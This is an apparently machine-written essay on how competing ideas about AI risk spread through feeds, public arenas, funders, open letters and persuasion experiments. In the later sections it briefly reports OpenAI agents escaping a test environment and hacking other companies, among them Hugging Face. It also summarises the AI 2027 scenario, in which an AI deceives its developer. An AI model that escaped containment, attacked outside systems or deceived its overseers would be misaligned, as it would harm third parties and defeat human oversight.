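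Popularity is therefore weak evidence of merit. Someone studying only the eight big successes could find something clever in each, but in this model the other 992 posts were just as good. Quality can still matter, since the table shows that a post averaging 1.1 reposts is far more likely to reach 10,000 copies than one averaging 0.9. A very popular post may well have had an advantage, but that advantage is in being reposted, and people repost things for being funny or infuriating as well as for being true. The popularity of "we must beat China" is weak evidence that the United States is in a race it can win.

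A good fit between such a model and real data doesn't prove that luck caused the pattern, since other processes can produce it too. Researchers use these models as *null models*, baselines that show what to expect if no idea has an advantage. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* found that the one-meme screen was too simple to match how popularity changes over time, and gave its simulated users longer memories. Plata, Pigani and colleagues (2020), in *Neutral Theory for competing attention in social networks*, used mathematics from ecology, where similar models treat all species as equals. They found that ideas die out faster, on average, when users invent more new ones, when users have more connections, and when a few accounts have a very large share of followers. Their model also matched data from Twitter, though they noted that nobody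 had yet analysed the popularity of memes systematically.

These models omit much of what affects the spread of political ideas. The owner of a newspaper or platform can promote an idea, and a television programme can introduce one to millions of people at once. Ranking algorithms decide which posts users see first, whereas in Gleeson's model every follower sees every post. Lerman (2016), in *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits*, argues that a post's position in the feed and visible signs of its popularity determine whether people see it and how likely they are to share it. A platform that ranks popular posts higher will tend to magnify early luck. The models also omit real differences in quality, although *Analytical study of quality-biased competition dynamics for memes in social media* (2018) adds them by giving each meme a score between 0 and 1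 to represent its quality.

### From posts to public issues

Public issues compete for space in newspapers and time in legislatures. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk set out the best-known version of this argument in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They used the term *public arenas* for the places where people discuss social problems, such as the news media, legislatures, courts and foundations. Each arena has a limited *carrying capacity*. A newspaper has only so many columns and reporters, and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. The number of problems that receive public attention therefore depends on the capacity of these arenas, not just on how many harmful conditions exist.

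Hilgartner and Bosk thought that editors, officials and campaigners favour problems that are dramatic and new, and that fit the concerns of powerful groups. A problem becomes less dramatic with repetition, so campaigners have to keep finding new ways to present it. Arenas also influence one another. A newspaper investigation may lead to a hearing, which gives reporters another story, so a problem that succeeds in one arena often spreads to the rest.

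AI is involved in two kinds of competition for attention. AI as a whole competes with unrelated problems such as housing costs and war. People also compete to define the AI problem, for example as discrimination by current software or as the possible loss of control over future software. Both definitions can gain attention if AI as a whole is getting more of it. Editors can hire more reporters to cover AI and legislators can schedule more hearings on it, leaving less attention for some other subject.

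The economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes how public attention to a problem changes over time. Experts usually know about a problem well before the public does. Then dramatic events alarm people, who at first feel confident that society can solve the problem. Their enthusiasm fades as they learn what a solution would cost and how many people benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Some become discouraged, others get bored, and a newer issue attracts their attention. The older problem still gets more attention than it did before the public discovered it, partly because the agencies and programmes created when interest was highest often survive.

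Public interest in AI extinction followed the early part of Downs's cycle in 2023. Google searches surged in the spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists issued public warnings, and then fell back. But the 2026 letter from employees of AI companies shows that the subject did not go away, and Downs expected occasional revivals. His cycle best describes attention to problems that most people do not experience directly. If AI begins to affect many people's jobs, concern about work may last longer than he would predict.

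More recent data suggest that public attention also shifts faster than it used to. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* reports that the peak popularity of individual topics has stayed about the same, but topics now rise and fall more steeply and the public switches between them more often. The pattern appeared in several kinds of media but was much weaker in systems for communicating knowledge. A campaign that needs years of steady attention, such as one for an international treaty, therefore faces a harder task than one that needs a single vote.

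### The charge of distraction

Critics of the catastrophic-risk vision often say that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes. In the magazine Noema in July 2023, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar explained how this could happen. People and institutions have limited attention, they argued, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on one subject. They were mostly concerned about neglected problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics.

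AlgorithmWatch, which complains that a focus on distant risks suits technology companies, is more concerned with AI policy itself. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, said in 2023 that treating existing harms as less important than hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The charge that distant risks distract from present harms can therefore mean that ordinary people stop worrying about those harms, or that institutions stop spending time and money on them.

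In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether these narratives distract ordinary people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

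Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on views of *present* harms, where a negative number would support the charge that they distract from those harms.

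| Question about present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious would they be? (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. If the drop had appeared again, it would have been real evidence of distraction, because participants would have taken present harms less seriously after reading about extinction. But the third experiment, which had more participants, found a small change in the opposite direction. Across the experiment, people also considered present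 harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing present harms.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says that information about existential risk clearly increases concern about present harms. The evidence for that is too weak, since the increase in the first experiment shrank when the researchers repeated the test. One reader also pointed out that the finding does not establish whether talk of present harms makes people less worried about extinction.

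### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

These experiments cannot settle whether institutions have neglected present harms. Hoes and Gilardi decided what each participant would read, so the experiments did not capture the earlier competition for attention that occurs when editors choose which stories to print. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. Reading five headlines also differs from following months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes made the limited claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

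Government actions in 2023 give only limited support to the charge that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order that October followed months of publicity about extinction but still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November gives the charge more support. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. They may have been right, but a world summit's agenda has limited room, and the critics were concerned about competition for this kind of attention.

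Funders also kept supporting the present-harms camp. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising its annual support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year over the same period. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but did not say how soon they would spend it.

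Public interest in the camp's subjects mostly held up as well. Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. Interest in autonomous weapons fell. Searches for most of the particular critics and research institutes rose or barely changed.

These figures are evidence against a severe and immediate loss of attention or money, but they could hide a smaller loss. ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, and present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had been talking about extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the awards of 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. To measure distraction properly, a researcher would need to compare similar newsrooms or committees that gave different amounts of time to extinction for some unrelated reason, and count what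 else they covered.

Later events in Washington suggest that people worried about AI bias and people worried about extinction may have had more to fear from a third camp, which supported acceleration and the race with China, than from each other. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered both present and existential risks, and soon issued its own order on American leadership in AI. Both groups lost influence in the White House to the third camp.

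### Rivals as publicity

Arvind Narayanan, who helped develop the normal-technology vision, once accepted the argument about distraction but has since said he was wrong. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he said the argument had not held up for either the opinions of individuals or the influence of organised coalitions. He said the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. The blog post itself is less positive about the relationship. It blames the ethics camp for making "safety" an unwelcome word among Trump officials and many members of Congress, which made it harder to interest them in existential risk.

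Attention to one idea can spread to related ideas as well as draw attention away from them. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* suggests that a very popular book in an unusual genre may lead readers to others like it. Something similar may have happened in the spring of 2023, when warnings of human extinction from AI were in the news. Several of the best-known sceptics of those warnings suddenly gained Twitter followers, including the linguist Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Narayanan. The timing does not prove that the warnings caused the increases, but reporters covering a warning often look for someone to dispute it.

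Critics also publicise the ideas they reject. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which gave the doomsday idea more attention. It prompted a reply, *Big bang, low bar*, which defended taking existential risk seriously and, in doing so, restated the editors' case to new readers.

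## How communities, funders and open letters carry ideas

In models of a crowded feed, someone who sees a post once may repeat it. That assumption is more reasonable for a joke or a hashtag, which people can pass on with almost no effort or risk, than for the belief that AI may kill everyone or that delaying AI is a kind of murder. People who defend such views in public can lose professional standing, and people who act on them may change careers. One headline rarely persuades anyone to take those steps, but several friends or colleagues who have already taken them might.

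### Beliefs that need more than one believer

In what researchers call a *simple contagion*, such as the spread of a disease or a piece of news, one contact is usually enough. In a *complex contagion*, people usually need contact with several sources before they adopt a behaviour or belief, because each additional believer makes the belief seem less eccentric and leaves a new convert less isolated.

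The two kinds of contagion spread best in different social networks. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a circle, each knows the two nearest people on each side, and nobody adopts a belief until two acquaintances hold it. If persons 1 and 2 hold the belief, person 3 adopts it because he knows them both. Person 4 knows persons 2 and 3 and adopts it next, and the belief eventually reaches everyone. If each person instead has four acquaintances chosen at random from the whole thousand, persons 1 and 2 have less than a 2% chance of sharing one, so the belief almost always stops with them. A rumour that needs only one contact would spread faster in the random network, because some acquaintances would be on the far side of the circle.

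The sociologist Damon Centola tested this idea with real people in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 participants from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not contact their buddies, but they received an email whenever one registered for a new health forum and could then decide whether to join. Nobody outside the experiment knew about the forum, so advertising and press coverage could not affect the result.

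Centola ran six trials, each with two networks of the same size (98 to 144 people). In the clustered network, a participant's buddies were often buddies with each other. In the random network, everyone had the same number of buddies, but few of those buddies were linked to each other. Centola had one person in each network send the first invitations, then let the process run for three weeks. On average, 53.8% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. The clustered network did better in every trial, according to *Spreading Behavior Online*, a page by his research group, the Network Dynamics Group. A second email made people significantly more likely to register than one alone. A third added a smaller increase, and further emails had no significant effect, possibly because few people received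 that many.

In ordinary life, people choose friends who already resemble them, so a group of friends who all fear AI may have formed because of the fear. The great strength of Centola's experiment is that it avoided this problem by assigning participants their buddies at random. But his networks were tiny, and registering for a free health forum is much easier than accepting an unpopular view about human extinction. Clustering also has a drawback, because people who keep hearing from the same few friends have fewer links to anyone else. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025) varied both the basic chance of adoption and the strength of reinforcement in a model, and they describe the result as a trade-off between reach and reinforcement. A close community may therefore be good at producing committed believers and poor at reaching the public.

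### How each camp built its channels

The catastrophic-risk camp began with a clustered network, which suits a complex contagion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started the online forum LessWrong in 2009 for people interested in reasoning well, who became known as rationalists. It shared many readers with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Members read the same essays, commented on each other's posts and met in person. A newcomer who doubted the argument about AI would hear it again from several people whose judgment they had come to respect on other subjects.

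Donors then created paid careers in what had been an online community. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and two years later it provided $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was backed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Much of the Georgetown centre's work concerned China, computer chips and national security, so a funder worried about catastrophe also paid for expertise that supporters of the race vision could use.

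Fellowships brought people from this network closer to legislators. In October 2023, the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the arrangement could turn lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and towards licensing rules that suit the largest companies. Horizon and its funder said the programme brought technical expertise into a government that lacked it, and Horizon denied steering fellows towards particular policies. Both accounts could be true, because a funder can leave fellows free to advise as they like and still affect the advice by paying for people with one kind of background. The presence of fellows in Congress shows only that the funder had reached it. To establish an effect, a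 researcher would have to compare what offices with and without fellows did on AI.

Even a board seat may not give people enough power to put their ideas into practice. In late 2023 the board of OpenAI's parent nonprofit removed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but he returned within days. Ethan Zuckerman writes in Prospect that the board included people who believed AI could destroy humanity, and that the dispute appeared to be about that danger. If so, people with this belief had reached the top of a leading AI company but could not overcome the resistance of its staff and investors.

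The acceleration camp relied more on publicity. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, grew on Twitter from 2022 through memes and pseudonymous accounts, and investors such as Andreessen adopted its label and defended its ideas on podcasts. This helped it reach many people in technology who might have had no interest in a long forum essay. The camp also has far more money behind it, if investment counts. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, announced in January 2026 that it had raised more than $15 billion. Investors expect a return on that money, so it is not comparable with a grant for research or advocacy. It influences ideas indirectly, by helping to create companies whose founders and employees have good reason to oppose restraint.

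Critics of AI's present harms spread their ideas largely through universities. Researchers held the first conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in 2018, where computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists could publish peer-reviewed work on biased systems. New institutes, including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's DAIR, took the findings to journalists and officials. DAIR opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations, about a fifteenth of what the Georgetown centre received at its founding. The funding gap between the two camps as a whole is probably smaller, since universities pay the salaries of many AI ethicists and nobody counts those salaries as donations to a cause.

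The race camp needed fewer institutions of its own because government departments, military contractors and security think tanks already existed to deal with foreign rivals. The normal-technology vision has the smallest institutional base, built around two Princeton computer scientists, a newsletter and the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### Which camps are epistemic communities?

In political science, an *epistemic community* is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and advise governments on it. In Peter Haas's 1992 account, its members share values, an explanation of the problem's causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Governments turn to such groups when they face a technical problem they do not understand. An epistemic community differs from a lobby because its members should change their advice if the evidence contradicts their explanation.

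The catastrophic-risk camp partly fits this definition. Two of its most prominent members, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are among the field's most honoured researchers. Its members agree that advanced AI could escape control, but they differ widely on the odds and on how to estimate them. Nate Soares of MIRI describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance of AI destroying civilisation and those who put it above 90%. The policies the camp's members support range from better testing to an international halt.

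Agreement on evidence is the camp's weakest point. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found a fragmented field with many bold but unsupported claims. Some papers define dangerous AI by its performance against humans, others by consciousness or self-awareness, which are much harder to observe. The review covers only papers that two academic databases listed in September 2024. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so their review leaves out much of what the camp's leading thinkers write. Still, officials will find it harder to tell from a forum than from a journal which claims have survived expert criticism.

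The present-harms camp is stronger on evidence. Its researchers can test whether a system misidentifies darker faces more often than lighter ones, and other researchers can repeat the test. But its policy aims range from auditing systems to refusing to build some of them at all. The acceleration camp is more a coalition of investors, founders and enthusiasts, and its authority comes from having built companies. The race camp includes recognised experts on China and on semiconductors, but they disagree on the basic question of whether selling chips to China strengthens or weakens American leadership. Narayanan and Kapoor explain clearly how technology spreads, and many economists would recognise their explanation, but the network of people who use it to advise governments is still small.

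### What the open letters asked

Open letters turn private agreement into a list of names that journalists and officials can see. Five of them, published between March 2023 and July 2026, differ in their requests and their signatories.

| Letter | Request | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, FLI, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio and Musk | The leading companies did not pause |
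| Extinction statement, Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hundreds of experts, with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | The president of the European Commission repeated its warning |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, FLI, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000 people | No government imposed a prohibition |
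| *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 24 July 2026 | Avoid premature restrictions on open models | More than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August | OpenAI and Google joined after the launch |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | 1,324 employees of AI companies by 2 August | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

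The two letters of 2023 show how the wording of a request affects who signs. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the pause letter attracted leading researchers but no heads of AI companies apart from Musk. Signing it would have committed a chief executive to stopping work. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no measure against it. Time reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. They could accept a more frightening description of the danger because the statement required no immediate action from them.

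The extinction statement reached politicians. Bareis and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Such close wording is good evidence of copying. Their evidence that these ideas changed policy is weaker. They cite the Commission's choice of Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI, but his scientific reputation would have made him a natural candidate anyway. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harms, but CAIS influenced that bill by helping to draft it rather than by petition alone, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

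The ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance are better evidence of the acceleration camp's access to government than of concern about existential risk. Bareis and colleagues go too far when they argue that these ties helped move that risk to the centre of American policy, since Andreessen has spent years telling people to ignore it.

### A letter for companies and a letter for employees

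The two letters of July 2026 appeared four days apart and are often read as opposing manifestos. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text of the first, whose signatories argued that open-weight models make AI cheaper, prevent a few companies from controlling it, and let defenders study the capabilities attackers use. They conceded that nobody can recall a model after its release. They asked policymakers to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, to pay for shared data and testing tools, and not to confuse theft with *distillation*, the common practice of training one model on another's outputs.

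Nvidia's Jensen Huang launched the letter with 25 signatories (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and stood to gain most if Washington restricted open models. Self-interest seemed to explain their absence that day, but the explanation was less convincing by 3 August, when the list had grown more than tenfold and included OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the launch, it published its own position, denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open weights but calling for action against industrial-scale distillation (Willison, 2026).

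Many of those who did sign had an obvious self-interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and start-ups that build on free models benefit if those models stay free. Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and dozens of young companies also signed, as one would expect if venture capital is the acceleration camp's main channel. But the list also includes Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, nonprofits that have argued for open software for decades.

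The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from individuals. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted tools for slowing development in case that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder also stresses in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

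That restraint probably made the long list of signatories possible, because people could sign without agreeing on how likely disaster was. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the drafters for separating preparation from action, choosing "pacing" over words such as "pause", and not naming the worst dangers. Soares thought the text was "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who gave a bridge similar odds of collapse would close it at once, and that a phrase such as "emerging risks" lets the public think of hacking when some signatories mean the end of humanity.

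The signatories' personal comments support his point about the ambiguity. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll could imagine an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee signed but opposed stopping and promised accelerationist followers to fight a permanent pause. So the 1,324 signatures are evidence that many AI workers want the option of slowing down, but poor evidence of how many want to use it. Comparing 1,324 with 270 also doesn't show which letter is more popular, because one list counts people and the other counts organisations. OpenAI appears on one list and endorsed the other letter. The two requests are compatible in principle, although tools for pacing AI would be harder to apply to models that anyone can copy.

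### Signatures inside a cluster

*Pacing the Frontier* is also rare evidence of how a risky opinion spreads among colleagues. A plain-text copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day of publication. Willison found 1,324 five days later, only 17% more. Most people must therefore have signed through contacts within the industry before the public knew of the letter. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, which suggests that almost a quarter still expected to suffer consequences if they were identified.

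Support varied between companies. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, searched the list for company names and took staff totals from LinkedIn. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed (546 of 5,567), compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The figures are rough, but the differences are large. They fit complex contagion, because an Anthropic employee was more likely to know several people who had signed, but other explanations fit just as well. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, which made signing safer there. Centola's experiment removed these complications, which isn't possible in a workplace.

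John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps to establish *common knowledge*. In game theory, this means something that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. A hundred engineers may each worry but stay silent because each thinks the others are calm. Once they see each other's names on the statement, speaking up is easier.

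In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that they had all been saying this and that it was "just public-facing now". Employees at several companies discussed his posts in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. The newspaper spoke to a dozen employees, so its account shows that these conversations took place but not how common they were.

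Nobody has yet separated the letter's effect from that of a hack disclosed a week before it appeared. OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook Altman, who afterwards said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". By September he was telling employees that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also opens with the incidents, calling them a "warning shot". The letter may have given officials and executives a word, "pacing", for a response they were already considering.

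### *AI 2027* and its readers

A story can reach people who would never read a policy paper. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. The scenario describes, month by month, how an American company automates its own research and, under pressure from competition with China, continues despite signs that its AI is deceiving the company. It has two endings, one in which the race goes on and AI kills humanity, and one in which the company slows down in time.

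The scenario reached the White House within weeks. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast in May 2025, and Vance, who appeared on the same programme soon afterwards, said he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might carry on. He was still reasoning in terms of the race that the scenario had warned about. He took the danger seriously enough to discuss it, but there is no sign that the scenario changed what the administration did that year.

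The AI 2027 team has since checked its predictions, which few advocates do. In early 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule. If progress stayed at 65%, developments that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years. Even in April 2025, several of the authors thought 2027 was too early as a central estimate, but the title didn't convey this and many readers missed it.

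The letter *Pacing the Frontier* also influenced Kokotajlo's forecasts. After it appeared, he revised his published probabilities for how governments and companies will handle advanced AI, and thezvi describes him as substantially more optimistic that they will choose wisely. Kokotajlo said he was responding largely to the letter, but also to other evidence from the previous two months, and he called the numbers guesses.

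## What arguments about AI change in public opinion

Kokotajlo, who revised his forecasts after the employees' letter, studies AI full time. Most people encounter arguments about AI only briefly, in a headline, a talk or a chatbot's reply. Studies of these encounters seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure different kinds of change in opinion.

### Awareness, belief, priority and support

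A message can make people aware of an idea, change how likely they think it is, make it a higher priority for them, or increase their support for a policy. Suppose a nurse hears on the radio, for the first time, that some scientists think AI could cause human extinction, and she raises her estimate of the chance from almost nothing to 5%. At the next election she still votes based on rents and hospital staffing. She also still thinks companies should test AI systems before selling them, as she did before the broadcast. A pollster who asked her about probability would conclude that the broadcast had worked, while one who asked about her vote or safety testing would conclude that it had failed.

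People can support regulation without fearing catastrophe. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups of conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. In the July round, participants supported six measures, including a "kill switch" and mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports a survey in which 43% of people who expected AI to be very good for the country still thought the government had regulated it too little.

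Awareness of AI regulation and support for it also depend on different factors. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned rules. Support for legal requirements depended more on political leaning and on whether people thought those rules were adequate.

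### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes discussing objections raised by Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions before and after the event. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys.

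The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. The average answer, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 moved up and six moved down.

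| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from two people. Attendees also described their familiarity only after the talk, which may have affected how much they thought they had known.

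The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the 2023 extinction statement. Agreement was already 93% before the talk, which left almost no room for an increase, and it rose to 96% afterward. In other polls, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People can agree with it without giving up any other priority, however, so these results do not show whether they rank AI above housing or health care.

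People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unlikely to resemble the public. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice or wanting to agree with a speaker. They also did not repeat the questions weeks later. Soares was the speaker as well as a co-author of the study, and he heads an organisation that campaigns on the subject.

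### What randomised tests found

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. The experiment isolated the effect of a message by randomly assigning participants to read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation, or to a control group that read none. The optimistic version promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

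In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could also choose from petitions on Change.org, and 45% of the control group were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about three points. The pessimistic statement made no significant difference to willingness, although it had increased support for political intervention. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition.

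Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. That fits their results for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaign for regulation would use. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The smaller sample could have hidden a slight effect, and the American presidential election took place in between.

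Those statements were about work rather than extinction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers, and on how far users and developers were responsible for harm, hardly changed. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, the belief such warnings might seem most likely to affect. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction had also changed beliefs only modestly.

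The finding about safety testing is less certain than the one about society. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may account for part of the change. They also had 718 other people read neutral explanations of AI, with or without phrases that made the systems sound human. The wording had little effect in a single sitting, though it might matter over years of exposure.

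The subject of a warning seems to matter more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Engagious likewise recommends starting with present problems. In its July focus groups, liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's escaped agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and after hearing about it, many found catastrophe plausible.

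This evidence is useful for understanding how people reason, but it is weak on the size of the effect. Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, changed other parts of them between rounds, and does not name a sponsor. It also tested a script in favour of rapid AI progress, but describes that script as full of weak arguments, so we can learn little from its failure about how a better case for acceleration would do. Favourable messages can work. In two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people about scientific consensus increased their support for AI.

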